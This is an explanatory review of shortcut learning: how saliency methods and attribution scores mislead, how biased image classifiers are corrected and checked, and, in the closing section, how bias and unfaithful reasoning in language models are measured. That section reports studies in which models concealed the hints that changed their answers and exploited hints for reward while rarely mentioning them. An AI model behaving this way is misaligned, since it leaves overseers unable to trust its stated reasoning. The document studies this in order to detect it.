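The strongest recent evidence of false alarms comes from *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similarly watermarked photographs but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

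The team then explained all the networks' decisions with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and the version of LRP that had marked the source tag on horse photographs. The methods gave watermarked pixels about twice the average importance, regardless of what the network had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance of that region, but only 2% to 3% depended on whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training. The methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, with no trained model, produced similar pictures.

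Clark and colleagues also reversed the number code for color, so that low numbers meant bright pixels instead of dark ones. The photographs looked the same, and the networks were about as accurate. But two of the methods now gave the watermarked region less importance than the same region without a watermark. Those methods evidently responded to the size of the numbers in the input.

A heatmap that marks a watermark is very weak evidence that a model relies on it if the method marks the watermark almost as often for models that don't. Suppose 20% of models rely on a watermark, and a method marks it for 95% of those models and 90% of the others. Of 1,000 models, the method marks the watermark for 190 that rely on it and 720 that don't. The probability that a marked model relies on the watermark is therefore 190/910, or about 21%, compared with 20% before seeing the heatmap.

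An important limit of the study is that Clark and colleagues ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. A network that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs might consistently score it as evidence for "dog", while another network's scores might be positive in some photographs and negative in others. The horse classifier may still have used the source tag, but the results imply that a heatmap alone could not have established this.

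*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) found that training does affect heatmaps. The researchers trained several networks to tell horses from zebras, putting a watermark on a different share of the zebra photographs each time. They added up LRP scores over image segments, such as the eyes, and compared the segments across many watermarked test photographs. The watermark stood out clearly once it had been on about 15% of the training zebra photographs. This study measured importance against meaningful parts of the animal, while the other measured it against the average pixel. Both compared several models, which reveals more than a single heatmap does.

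*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) turns such comparisons into an audit. It uses heatmaps from three networks: the audited model (T), a reference model trained on data balanced by an attribute such as sex (B), and a model that predicts the attribute itself (A). It ranks the pixels in each heatmap and calculates how closely T resembles A once their shared resemblance to B is removed. The standard formula for this partial correlation is

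r(T,A | B) = [r(T,A) − r(T,B) r(A,B)] / √{[1 − r(T,B)²][1 − r(A,B)²]}

For example, T and A might have a correlation of 0.6, which looks suspicious. But if the correlation is 0.9 between T and B and 0.65 between A and B, the partial correlation between T and A, controlling for B, is only 0.05. Nearly all of the resemblance between T and A is therefore shared with the reference model, as it would be if all three heatmaps marked the same sharp edges. The method needs a record of the attribute, so it cannot find a shortcut linked to an unrecorded one.

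### What checks on an explanation prove

Developers usually don't have both a faulty and a sound version of their model to compare, so they need ways to check an explanation of the model they have.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps as a trained network's weights, its adjustable numbers, were replaced with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back. A heatmap that stays the same cannot reflect what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its heatmaps changed almost at once in which pixels counted for or against the answer, but a person could still make out the shape of the photographed bird in them.

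In a related test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, and its heatmaps looked plausible.

Failing either test is a good reason not to use a method to find faults. Passing proves only that the heatmap depends on the weights or the labels. A program that used the weights to choose random pixel colors would pass the weight test without explaining anything. A method can also fail the test unfairly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed a modified test in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with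 image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the weights are randomized.

A deletion test checks an explanation against the model's behavior. The software erases features in the order the explanation ranks them, most important first, and records the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation is rated. In the earlier example of the tagged X-ray, erasing the tag and then the lesion lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1. Erasing the lesion first lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.1. The average height of the curve is 0.4 when the tag is erased first and 0.6 when the lesion is, so the test correctly favors an explanation that ranks the tag first, because erasing the tag lowers the output more.

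Passing a deletion test shows that the output depends on the erased features, at least when they are erased in that way. The test can therefore catch a heatmap that marks a watermark the model ignores, because erasing the watermark does not change the output. However, erasing features can also disrupt the output by creating unfamiliar images, as the previous section described. Some developers retrain the model after each deletion to avoid this, but then they are no longer testing the original model. Colin and colleagues note that the test also favors explanation methods that erase features in the same way internally. A good score does not mean that people will learn more from an explanation. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, the methods that helped people least were among the best on deletion tests.

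Explanation methods can agree because they are mathematically similar, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proved that methods satisfying a common set of mathematical requirements tend to give similar scores. In some networks, one version of LRP is mathematically equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, so the scores are identical. All five methods in Clark and colleagues' study agreed about the watermark, even for networks that had never seen it in training. Agreement between methods that work differently, such as a heatmap and an intervention test, is stronger evidence.

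Explanations may disagree because the models themselves differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two equally accurate models read the same X-rays, but one relies more on the tag and the other relies more on the lesion. A faithful ranking must put the tag first for one model and the lesion first for the other, while a stable ranking must give the same order for both. The only way to meet both requirements is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. When a developer retrains a model, an explanation of the old version may therefore be wrong for the new one. The result does not rule out a faithful explanation of one fixed model.

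A party with an interest in the result can also make explanations misleading, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024).

### Inputs that help without predicting the label

An explanation can correctly report how a model calculates its answer and still mislead people about the data. Suppose a model receives two brightness readings from each X-ray, x₁ from the lung and x₂ from an empty corner. Illness adds 1 to x₁, and the scanner adds the same random amount to both readings. If y is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, then x₁ = y + x₂.

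| Patient | Corner, x₂ | Lung, x₁ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Healthy | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ill | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Healthy | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The corner reading does not indicate illness on its own, since 3 and 4 are equally common among ill and healthy patients. A lung reading of 4 is also ambiguous, because ill and healthy patients can both have it. But subtracting the corner reading from the lung reading gives the right answer every time. The best linear rule is f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which gives the uninformative corner reading a weight as large in magnitude as that of the informative lung reading. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the ill patient in the first row scores of 4 for the lung and −3 for the corner.

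Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor. The example is one that Haufe and colleagues use, with the sign of the noise reversed. They also give a more general example in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. If the correlation is *c* and the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the weights are in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, so the uninformative input gets zero weight only if *c* is zero. With c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is 1 to −1.01, and the uninformative input gets a slightly larger weight in magnitude than the informative one.

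Suppressors are probably common in medical data. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to judge whether a reading is unusually high. A large score for age would then not mean that age predicts the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute to remove its influence on another input.

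*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived formulas for the scores that common methods give in a problem with two inputs. Together with earlier work, it showed that gradients, LRP, LIME, integrated gradients, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can all give weight to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same weakness experimentally in many popular methods. Deletion tests do not catch this weakness, because erasing the suppressor x₂ makes the model less accurate. Using a readable model does not avoid it either, because a person inspecting the model would still see a weight of −1 on x₂.

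The score is a false alarm if a developer takes it to mean that x₂ predicts illness, but it correctly shows that the model uses x₂. In an intervention test, changing only the corner changes the output, while switching to a brighter scanner raises both readings and leaves the output the same. The model's dependence on x₂ can still be dangerous. If another hospital covers the corners with black padding, x₂ becomes 0, and the model outputs 3 or 4 for healthy patients instead of 0. A developer should therefore find out why the model uses an input before removing it or calling it a shortcut.

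One remedy is to measure how each input varies with the model's output instead of reading the weights. In the example, the output equals y, so the lung scores 1 and the corner scores 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended this idea to nonlinear models with PatternLocal, a method that starts from a local approximation such as LIME's. PatternLocal reduced false positives on a set of artificial images. For finding shortcuts, however, the basic approach has the same drawback as inferring absent features from present ones. If a model uses only hospital tags, the approach still attributes part of the output to lesions.

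### The impossibility theorems

Suppressors concern the link between an input and the label. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attribution scores can at least be used to predict how a model will respond to a change in its input. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores sum to the output minus the average output at the baseline. In a linear method, if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

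The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose its value is 1, the baseline is 0, and a developer wants to know whether the output would change if the value moved between 0.8 and 1.2. Completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). Four models are possible:

| Model | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | f(1.2) | Score | Output changes near 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
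| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes |

A model can score 0 or 0.5 whether or not it responds to small changes, because the score depends on the model's output at the baseline. That output can take any value without affecting what the model does near 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of features under two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of interest, as 0 is here. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior inside the range with simple straight-line behavior outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Then, for any rule that uses only the attribution scores to decide whether a model depends on a feature,

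specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of correctly identifying a model that depends on the feature, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of correctly identifying one that does not. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, so no such rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class, including ones that training might never produce, so it does not prove that attribution fails on typical networks. To test that, the team trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attribution scores predicted which changes mattered. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well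 on images. The image results are weak evidence about tags or watermarks, because each feature was a single pixel.

Some cases escape the theorem. If the model is linear, attribution scores describe its behavior exactly. For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds, because it does not depend on a distant baseline. A developer can also skip attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that if the output cannot change faster than *L* times the input, *n* random changes within a range δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

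1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time, and the test never flags a model that ignores the feature. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that might act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A developer who already suspects the watermark can avoid most of these runs by erasing the whole watermark at once, which takes one extra run per image.

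## Correcting the model or its data, and checking the correction

Once an intervention test has confirmed that a model uses a shortcut, developers can correct the data, the model or both. Most corrections require a record of which training examples contain the shortcut. Developers must also check separately that the correction worked, because ordinary test accuracy may not reveal a failed correction, just as it did not reveal the original fault.

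### Correcting the data

The simplest remedy is to collect more of the rare cases. In the earlier example, 475 of 500 ill patients have a hospital tag on their X-rays and 475 of 500 healthy patients do not, so the developers would look for more untagged ill patients and tagged healthy ones. If they can't find any, they can rebalance the existing data by counting each of the 50 exceptions 19 times in training, which makes tag and illness unrelated. But the data still contains only 25 different untagged ill patients, and a large network can memorize them while using the tag for everyone else.

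Editing the inputs, for example by cropping out the tag, removes the shortcut itself. This works only for marks that someone can locate, and the edit may create a new shortcut, as skull-stripping seems to have done in the Alzheimer's scans.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing cases artificially. Software produces counterfactual explanations for the training images, and an expert judges each one. Suppose the software changes the model's answer from "ill" to "healthy" by removing the tag. A doctor can see that the lesion is still there, so the procedure adds the edited X-ray to the training set with the label "ill". If the software removes the lesion instead, the new answer is correct and the procedure discards the image. The original version, in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), also added such images to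 the training set, with the new answer as the label.

CFKD does not require anyone to record which images have a tag. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) found that it works even when every training example follows the spurious correlation, because the software can generate images for groups that have no real examples.

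### Correcting the model

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect both lesions and tags, and that the last layer gives tags too much weight. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. With 25 untagged ill patients, the set contains only 100 of the 1,000 X-rays.

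Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) trains the whole network to reduce the highest loss of any group instead of the average loss. It does this by continually giving more weight to the groups with the highest losses. Developers must also limit how closely the network can fit the training data, or it may reduce the loss by memorizing the examples in the smallest groups.

Two other methods use a concept vector *v* for the shortcut. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, introduced a family of corrections that includes projection, which gives every image the same amount of the concept:

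a′ = a − (v · a − v · z)v

Here *a* is the image's activations, *z* is the average activations of images without the shortcut, and *v* has length 1. With v = (0.6, 0.8), an image with activations (3, 1) measures 2.6 along v, the "tag" direction. If untagged images average 0.6, the projection subtracts 2v, which leaves (1.8, −0.6). This removes the difference between tagged and untagged images along v before the later layers, but it also removes any sign of disease that lies in that direction.

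The second method leaves the activations in place and penalizes the model for responding to the concept. It adds a term to the usual training loss:

L = L_class + λ(∇ₐ[m · h(a)] · v)²

L_class measures classification errors, and h(a) is the list of class scores that the rest of the network computes from the activations. The list *m* sets how much each class counts, and a zero turns off the correction for that class. The expression in parentheses is the model's sensitivity to "tag", as in concept testing. Squaring it penalizes both positive and negative sensitivity, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, the gradient (2, −1) gave a sensitivity of 0.4, so with λ = 10 the penalty is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. If training changes the gradient to (2, −1.5), the sensitivity and the penalty fall to zero.

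Both methods depend on an accurate *v*. Developers usually calculate it from images of a single class. If they compared tagged and untagged X-rays from all patients, *v* would also point toward lesions, because most tagged X-rays come from ill patients.

### Five corrections compared

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested DFR, Group DRO, projection, the penalty and CFKD on the same biased networks. They used five image datasets:

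- **Squares:** artificial images of a dark or bright square, with background brightness as the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** celebrity portraits, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut.
- **Blond:** celebrity portraits, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17:** microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, with the hospital's characteristic color as the shortcut.
- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the shortcut.

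The first four datasets each had two versions of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut split one class evenly and the other 98% to 2%. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images (used to choose between versions of a model). The Follicles dataset kept its natural proportions.

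On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network had 99% accuracy on validation data but 55.3% on test data with equal groups, and 9.2% in the worst group. The next table gives the average group accuracy on test data when the methods that needed group labels received the true ones. The means in the last row are calculated from the study's figures.

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | CFKD | Penalty | Projection | Group DRO | DFR |
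|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
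| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| **Mean** | 64.7 | **84.1** | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The three methods based on explanations generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD was best on six of the nine versions. Its advantage was much smaller on the medical images (the two Camelyon17 versions and Follicles), where CFKD averaged 79.3% and Group DRO 77.6%.

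The methods rank differently by worst-group accuracy. CFKD was best on four versions. On the three medical ones, it averaged 49.6%, the lowest of the five methods, compared with 65.4% for Group DRO. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals but couldn't find the cause, partly because judging such images takes expertise in pathology.

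### What happens without true group labels

Developers rarely have group labels, so the study repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. It failed on both Blond versions, symmetric Camelyon17 and asymmetric Smiling. (One sentence in the paper lists symmetric Smiling as the failure, but its tables report labels and results for that version and leave the asymmetric one blank.)

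Even the usable labels could be inaccurate. In one class of symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy placed in the smallest group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers outlined clusters by hand, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for. With these labels, the penalty lowered average group accuracy on Follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%, whereas true labels had allowed it to raise accuracy to 79.8%.

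### How far to trust the ranking

CFKD needs no group labels, but it does need an expert. In the study, a network trained on data without the spurious correlation took the expert's place. A developer with a biased dataset would not have such a network. Bender and colleagues also tested labels from a person, but on Squares, where anyone can see the right answer. Those labels improved the model, while random labels reduced its accuracy to chance. The method also depends on the software that makes the counterfactuals. When they substituted three older programs on symmetric Camelyon17, two made the model worse and one left it unchanged.

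The study is not an independent test of CFKD. Bender helped devise the method, and both authors worked on the 2025 paper about it. That paper's CFKD scores for the symmetric versions and Follicles are identical to those in the table, so both sets of scores probably come from the same runs. Its DFR scores differ from the table's by up to 9.4 points. The largest difference is on Follicles, where DFR scored 73.3% in 2025 and 82.7% in 2026. This cuts CFKD's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2, measured on about 150 test images.

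DFR was also at a disadvantage. Except on Follicles, it had eight examples per group, taken from training images that the network usually already classified perfectly, so it had little error to learn from. DFR's inventors recommend using images that the network has not seen.

The tiny validation sets mainly hurt projection and the penalty, which have many settings to choose between. With two images in a group, misclassifying one changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. Even on Follicles, which had more validation images, validation accuracy favored a projection that scored 76.6% on test data over one that scored 81.1%. CFKD avoided this problem by choosing settings based on the share of counterfactuals that the substitute expert accepted as real changes of class.

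The results are therefore good evidence that creating new examples helps when a dataset has only a few exceptions, but weak evidence about larger datasets.

### Methods that use no explanations

Other 2026 methods look for the exceptions without using explanations. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) blurs each training image and flags it if the model's answer changes. The idea is that a model uses the shortcut for typical examples but memorizes the exceptions, so its answers on the exceptions change more easily. On the Waterbirds dataset, the test flagged about 70% of the exceptions and 3.5% to 7.3% of the other images. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images were real exceptions, but giving the flagged images more weight raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels gave 85.8%.

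This is one run on one dataset. Blurring may also simply hide the bird more than the background. If so, the test would work less well for a shortcut made of fine detail, such as a watermark.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, compare how several pretrained networks represent the same examples. Their method, CHORD, looks for examples closer to another class's average than to their own class's average. It then checks whether removing the suspected difference from the audited model's features moves those examples back to the right class. CHORD retrains the last layer with more weight on the examples that move back. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 93.1%. On the full set of celebrity portraits, with hair color as the label, it rose from 47.2% to 89.1%. Group DRO and DFR, which used group labels, reached 91.4% and 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9%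 and 88.3% on the portraits.

DFR's worst-group accuracy on hair color was only 35.8% and 41.8% in Delzer and Bender's study. The later experiment used a pretrained network and more than 200,000 portraits instead of 1,000, so the amount of data may matter more than whether a method uses explanations. Nobody has compared CFKD and CHORD on the same data.

On chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4% but lowered mean accuracy from 89.8% to 81.6%. A simpler method from the same team, introduced in *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had already reached 70.2% worst-group accuracy and 81.9% mean accuracy. Neither CHORD nor the blur test identifies the feature it corrects for, so developers cannot judge whether that feature was improper. The flagged examples might, for example, be patients with an unusual form of the disease.

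### How a correction can fail unnoticed

Removing a model's reliance on one shortcut can make its predictions worse for some patients if it still relies on another. Suppose a model adds up evidence from the lungs (weight 1), the tag (1.5) and the padding (1), and a positive total gives the right answer. For a patient whose tag is misleading but whose padding points the right way, the total is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the answer is right. If the developers remove the model's reliance on padding, the total becomes −0.5 and the answer is wrong. For a patient whose tag and padding both mislead, the same correction moves the total from −1.5 to −0.5, which is closer to correct. Alavi (2026) proved in *Peel, Don't Whack* that in such a model, correcting more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy but can make predictions worse for other groups.

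Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Correcting for only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on photographs where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting for both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. A developer who measured only the background groups would have missed the drop. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes, the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids the shortcuts people already know about.

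Wrong labels on edited images can undo a correction. To simulate a checker missing a change of class, Alavi swapped in a bird of the other class in some images but kept the old label. When 5% of the accepted edits had this error, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% in the model corrected only for background. Checking a sample of edits helps, but the sample must be large. If 50 sampled edits are all correct, the error rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 edits with no errors.

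A correction can also remove information the model needs. In the suppressor example, if a developer mistook the corner reading for a shortcut and removed it, the model would have only the lung reading, which cannot reliably separate ill patients from healthy ones. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) shows that L1 regularization, a general-purpose penalty that favors models with few inputs, may keep a shortcut and drop another feature that always occurs with it.

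A better heatmap does not prove a better model. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) tested training methods that push a model's attributions toward the relevant part of a medical image. These methods improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data, but reduced it when the two were similar. Many models that worked well on new data had poor heatmaps, and many with good heatmaps worked poorly, though the samples were small. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), a penalty that encouraged smoother attributions made heatmaps clearer while validation accuracy fell.

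The concept penalty has a similar weakness because it measures only the effect of small changes. In the earlier example of an output that had leveled off, the squared slope is about 0.001, so the penalty would be almost zero, yet removing the feature would lower the output by 0.993. A low penalty therefore doesn't prove that the correction worked.

### Checking the correction

The best check is a test set that was not used for training or choosing settings, with enough examples in every group. If a group's accuracy is about 80%, measuring it to within five points takes roughly 250 examples. The developers should report accuracy for every group before and after the correction, since average accuracy can stay the same while the worst group's accuracy falls.

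They can also vary how often the shortcut matches the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses test sets with the original correlation, no correlation and the reverse correlation. In the X-ray example, the tag-only model would score 95%, 50% and 5% on these sets, while the lung-reading model would score 92% on all three. A model that scores highest on the reversed set has probably been overcorrected and now treats a tag as a sign of health.

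To check whether the output still depends on the tag, the developers should repeat the original intervention test, adding and removing tags and comparing the average change in the output with the average change measured before the correction. Training the corrected model several times from different random starting points shows whether the improvement was luck.

The correction may have increased the model's reliance on something else, so it should be followed by a new search for shortcuts. The failed clusters in Delzer and Bender's study suggest where to look. On symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue, and on Blond it grouped portraits by background color. Either could be a second shortcut, but the study had no labels to test this.

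## Finding bias in language models

Unlike the chest X-ray models in the earlier sections, large language models usually have neither a dataset that developers can search nor a correct label for every input. Their training text can contain trillions of words, and reading one trillion at 250 words a minute would take about 7,600 years. A request such as "Should we interview this applicant?" has no recorded right answer, so a developer cannot calculate worst-group accuracy. However, a language model can write out reasons for its answers, which the X-ray models could not.

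Developers can work without the missing label by comparing answers to paired prompts. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, and measures the flip rate, the share of pairs that get different yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model screens each of 1,000 résumés twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. It accepts only the woman in 60 pairs and only the man in 20. The flip rate is 8%, and the acceptance rate is 4 percentage points higher for women. If it had accepted only the woman in 40 pairs and only the man in 40, the flip rate would still be 8%, but the acceptance rates would be equal.

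Paired prompts are a form of intervention test. They show that a name changes a model's decisions, but not why, or which other details would change them. To find out, developers examine the model's stated reasoning, activations and training data.

### Hints that change an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. To test whether this reasoning is complete, researchers add a cue to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the cues changed the answers without appearing in the models' explanations.

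In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two models trained to reason at length with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned it 39% of the time. With further training, models sometimes learned to exploit hints for reward, but their reasoning then mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

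Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were text, and the sixth moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested. The text hints were influential 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong link to model size.

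These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's main method used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method counted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgment and used a panel of three models to judge the rest.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
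|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All text hints** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge the first two hints, which apply social pressure. But by the second method, the professor's opinion is the hint they acknowledge most. Both results can be true, because a model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own deduction. An acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how acknowledgment was defined. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% as judged by Claude, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study, but this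 is poor evidence of progress because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the model may have changed.

A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. Some of the gap may just reflect short answers, since the models were prompted to select exactly one option.

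Another test measures whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Researchers cut the reasoning off at different points and ask the model for an answer each time. If the answer stops changing after the first few lines, the later lines probably did not determine it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites measurements of activations suggesting that some models reach an answer early and keep writing. Passing this test does not show that the reasoning is complete, because a model may need every written step and still omit the hint.

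Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is therefore only modest evidence that the hint had no influence. Suppose a hint influences 30% of a model's answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 70% of those cases and in no others. Of 100 answers, 79 come without a mention, and the hint influenced 9 of those. The missing mention lowers the probability of influence from 30% to 11%. If the reasoning mentions the hint in only 25% of the influenced answers, the probability falls only to 24%. If it never mentions the hint, the missing mention is no evidence.

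### Demographic details that the reasoning leaves out

Hint experiments start with a known influence. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unknown ones, using only the model's inputs and outputs:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and lists attributes that might affect a decision.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one that promotes the attribute and one that removes it. Another model screens out attributes whose edits also change something else, which eliminated 42% of them.
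3. The model under test decides on both versions, and software checks whether the decisions flip more often in one direction.
4. The software drops the attribute if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the pairs that flipped.

The third step uses McNemar's test, which counts only the flipped pairs. In the earlier example, a split of 60 to 20 gives a test statistic of (60 − 20)²/(60 + 20) = 20. If names made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 50,000 tries. The threshold is stricter for longer lists of attributes, which would otherwise produce false alarms by chance.

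The team tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. In one case, adding a sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision. Claude treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable when it rejected the loan, but as acceptable given good credit when it approved it. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the pairs in which the decision changed.

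All the gender biases that passed the filter favored women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favored minorities. The search also found effects that nobody had specified in advance. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. For a third of them, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, so the smaller ones are uncertain.

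To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The search found 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. This is a good detection rate, but the method cannot find a bias based on an attribute that is missing from the list in the first step.

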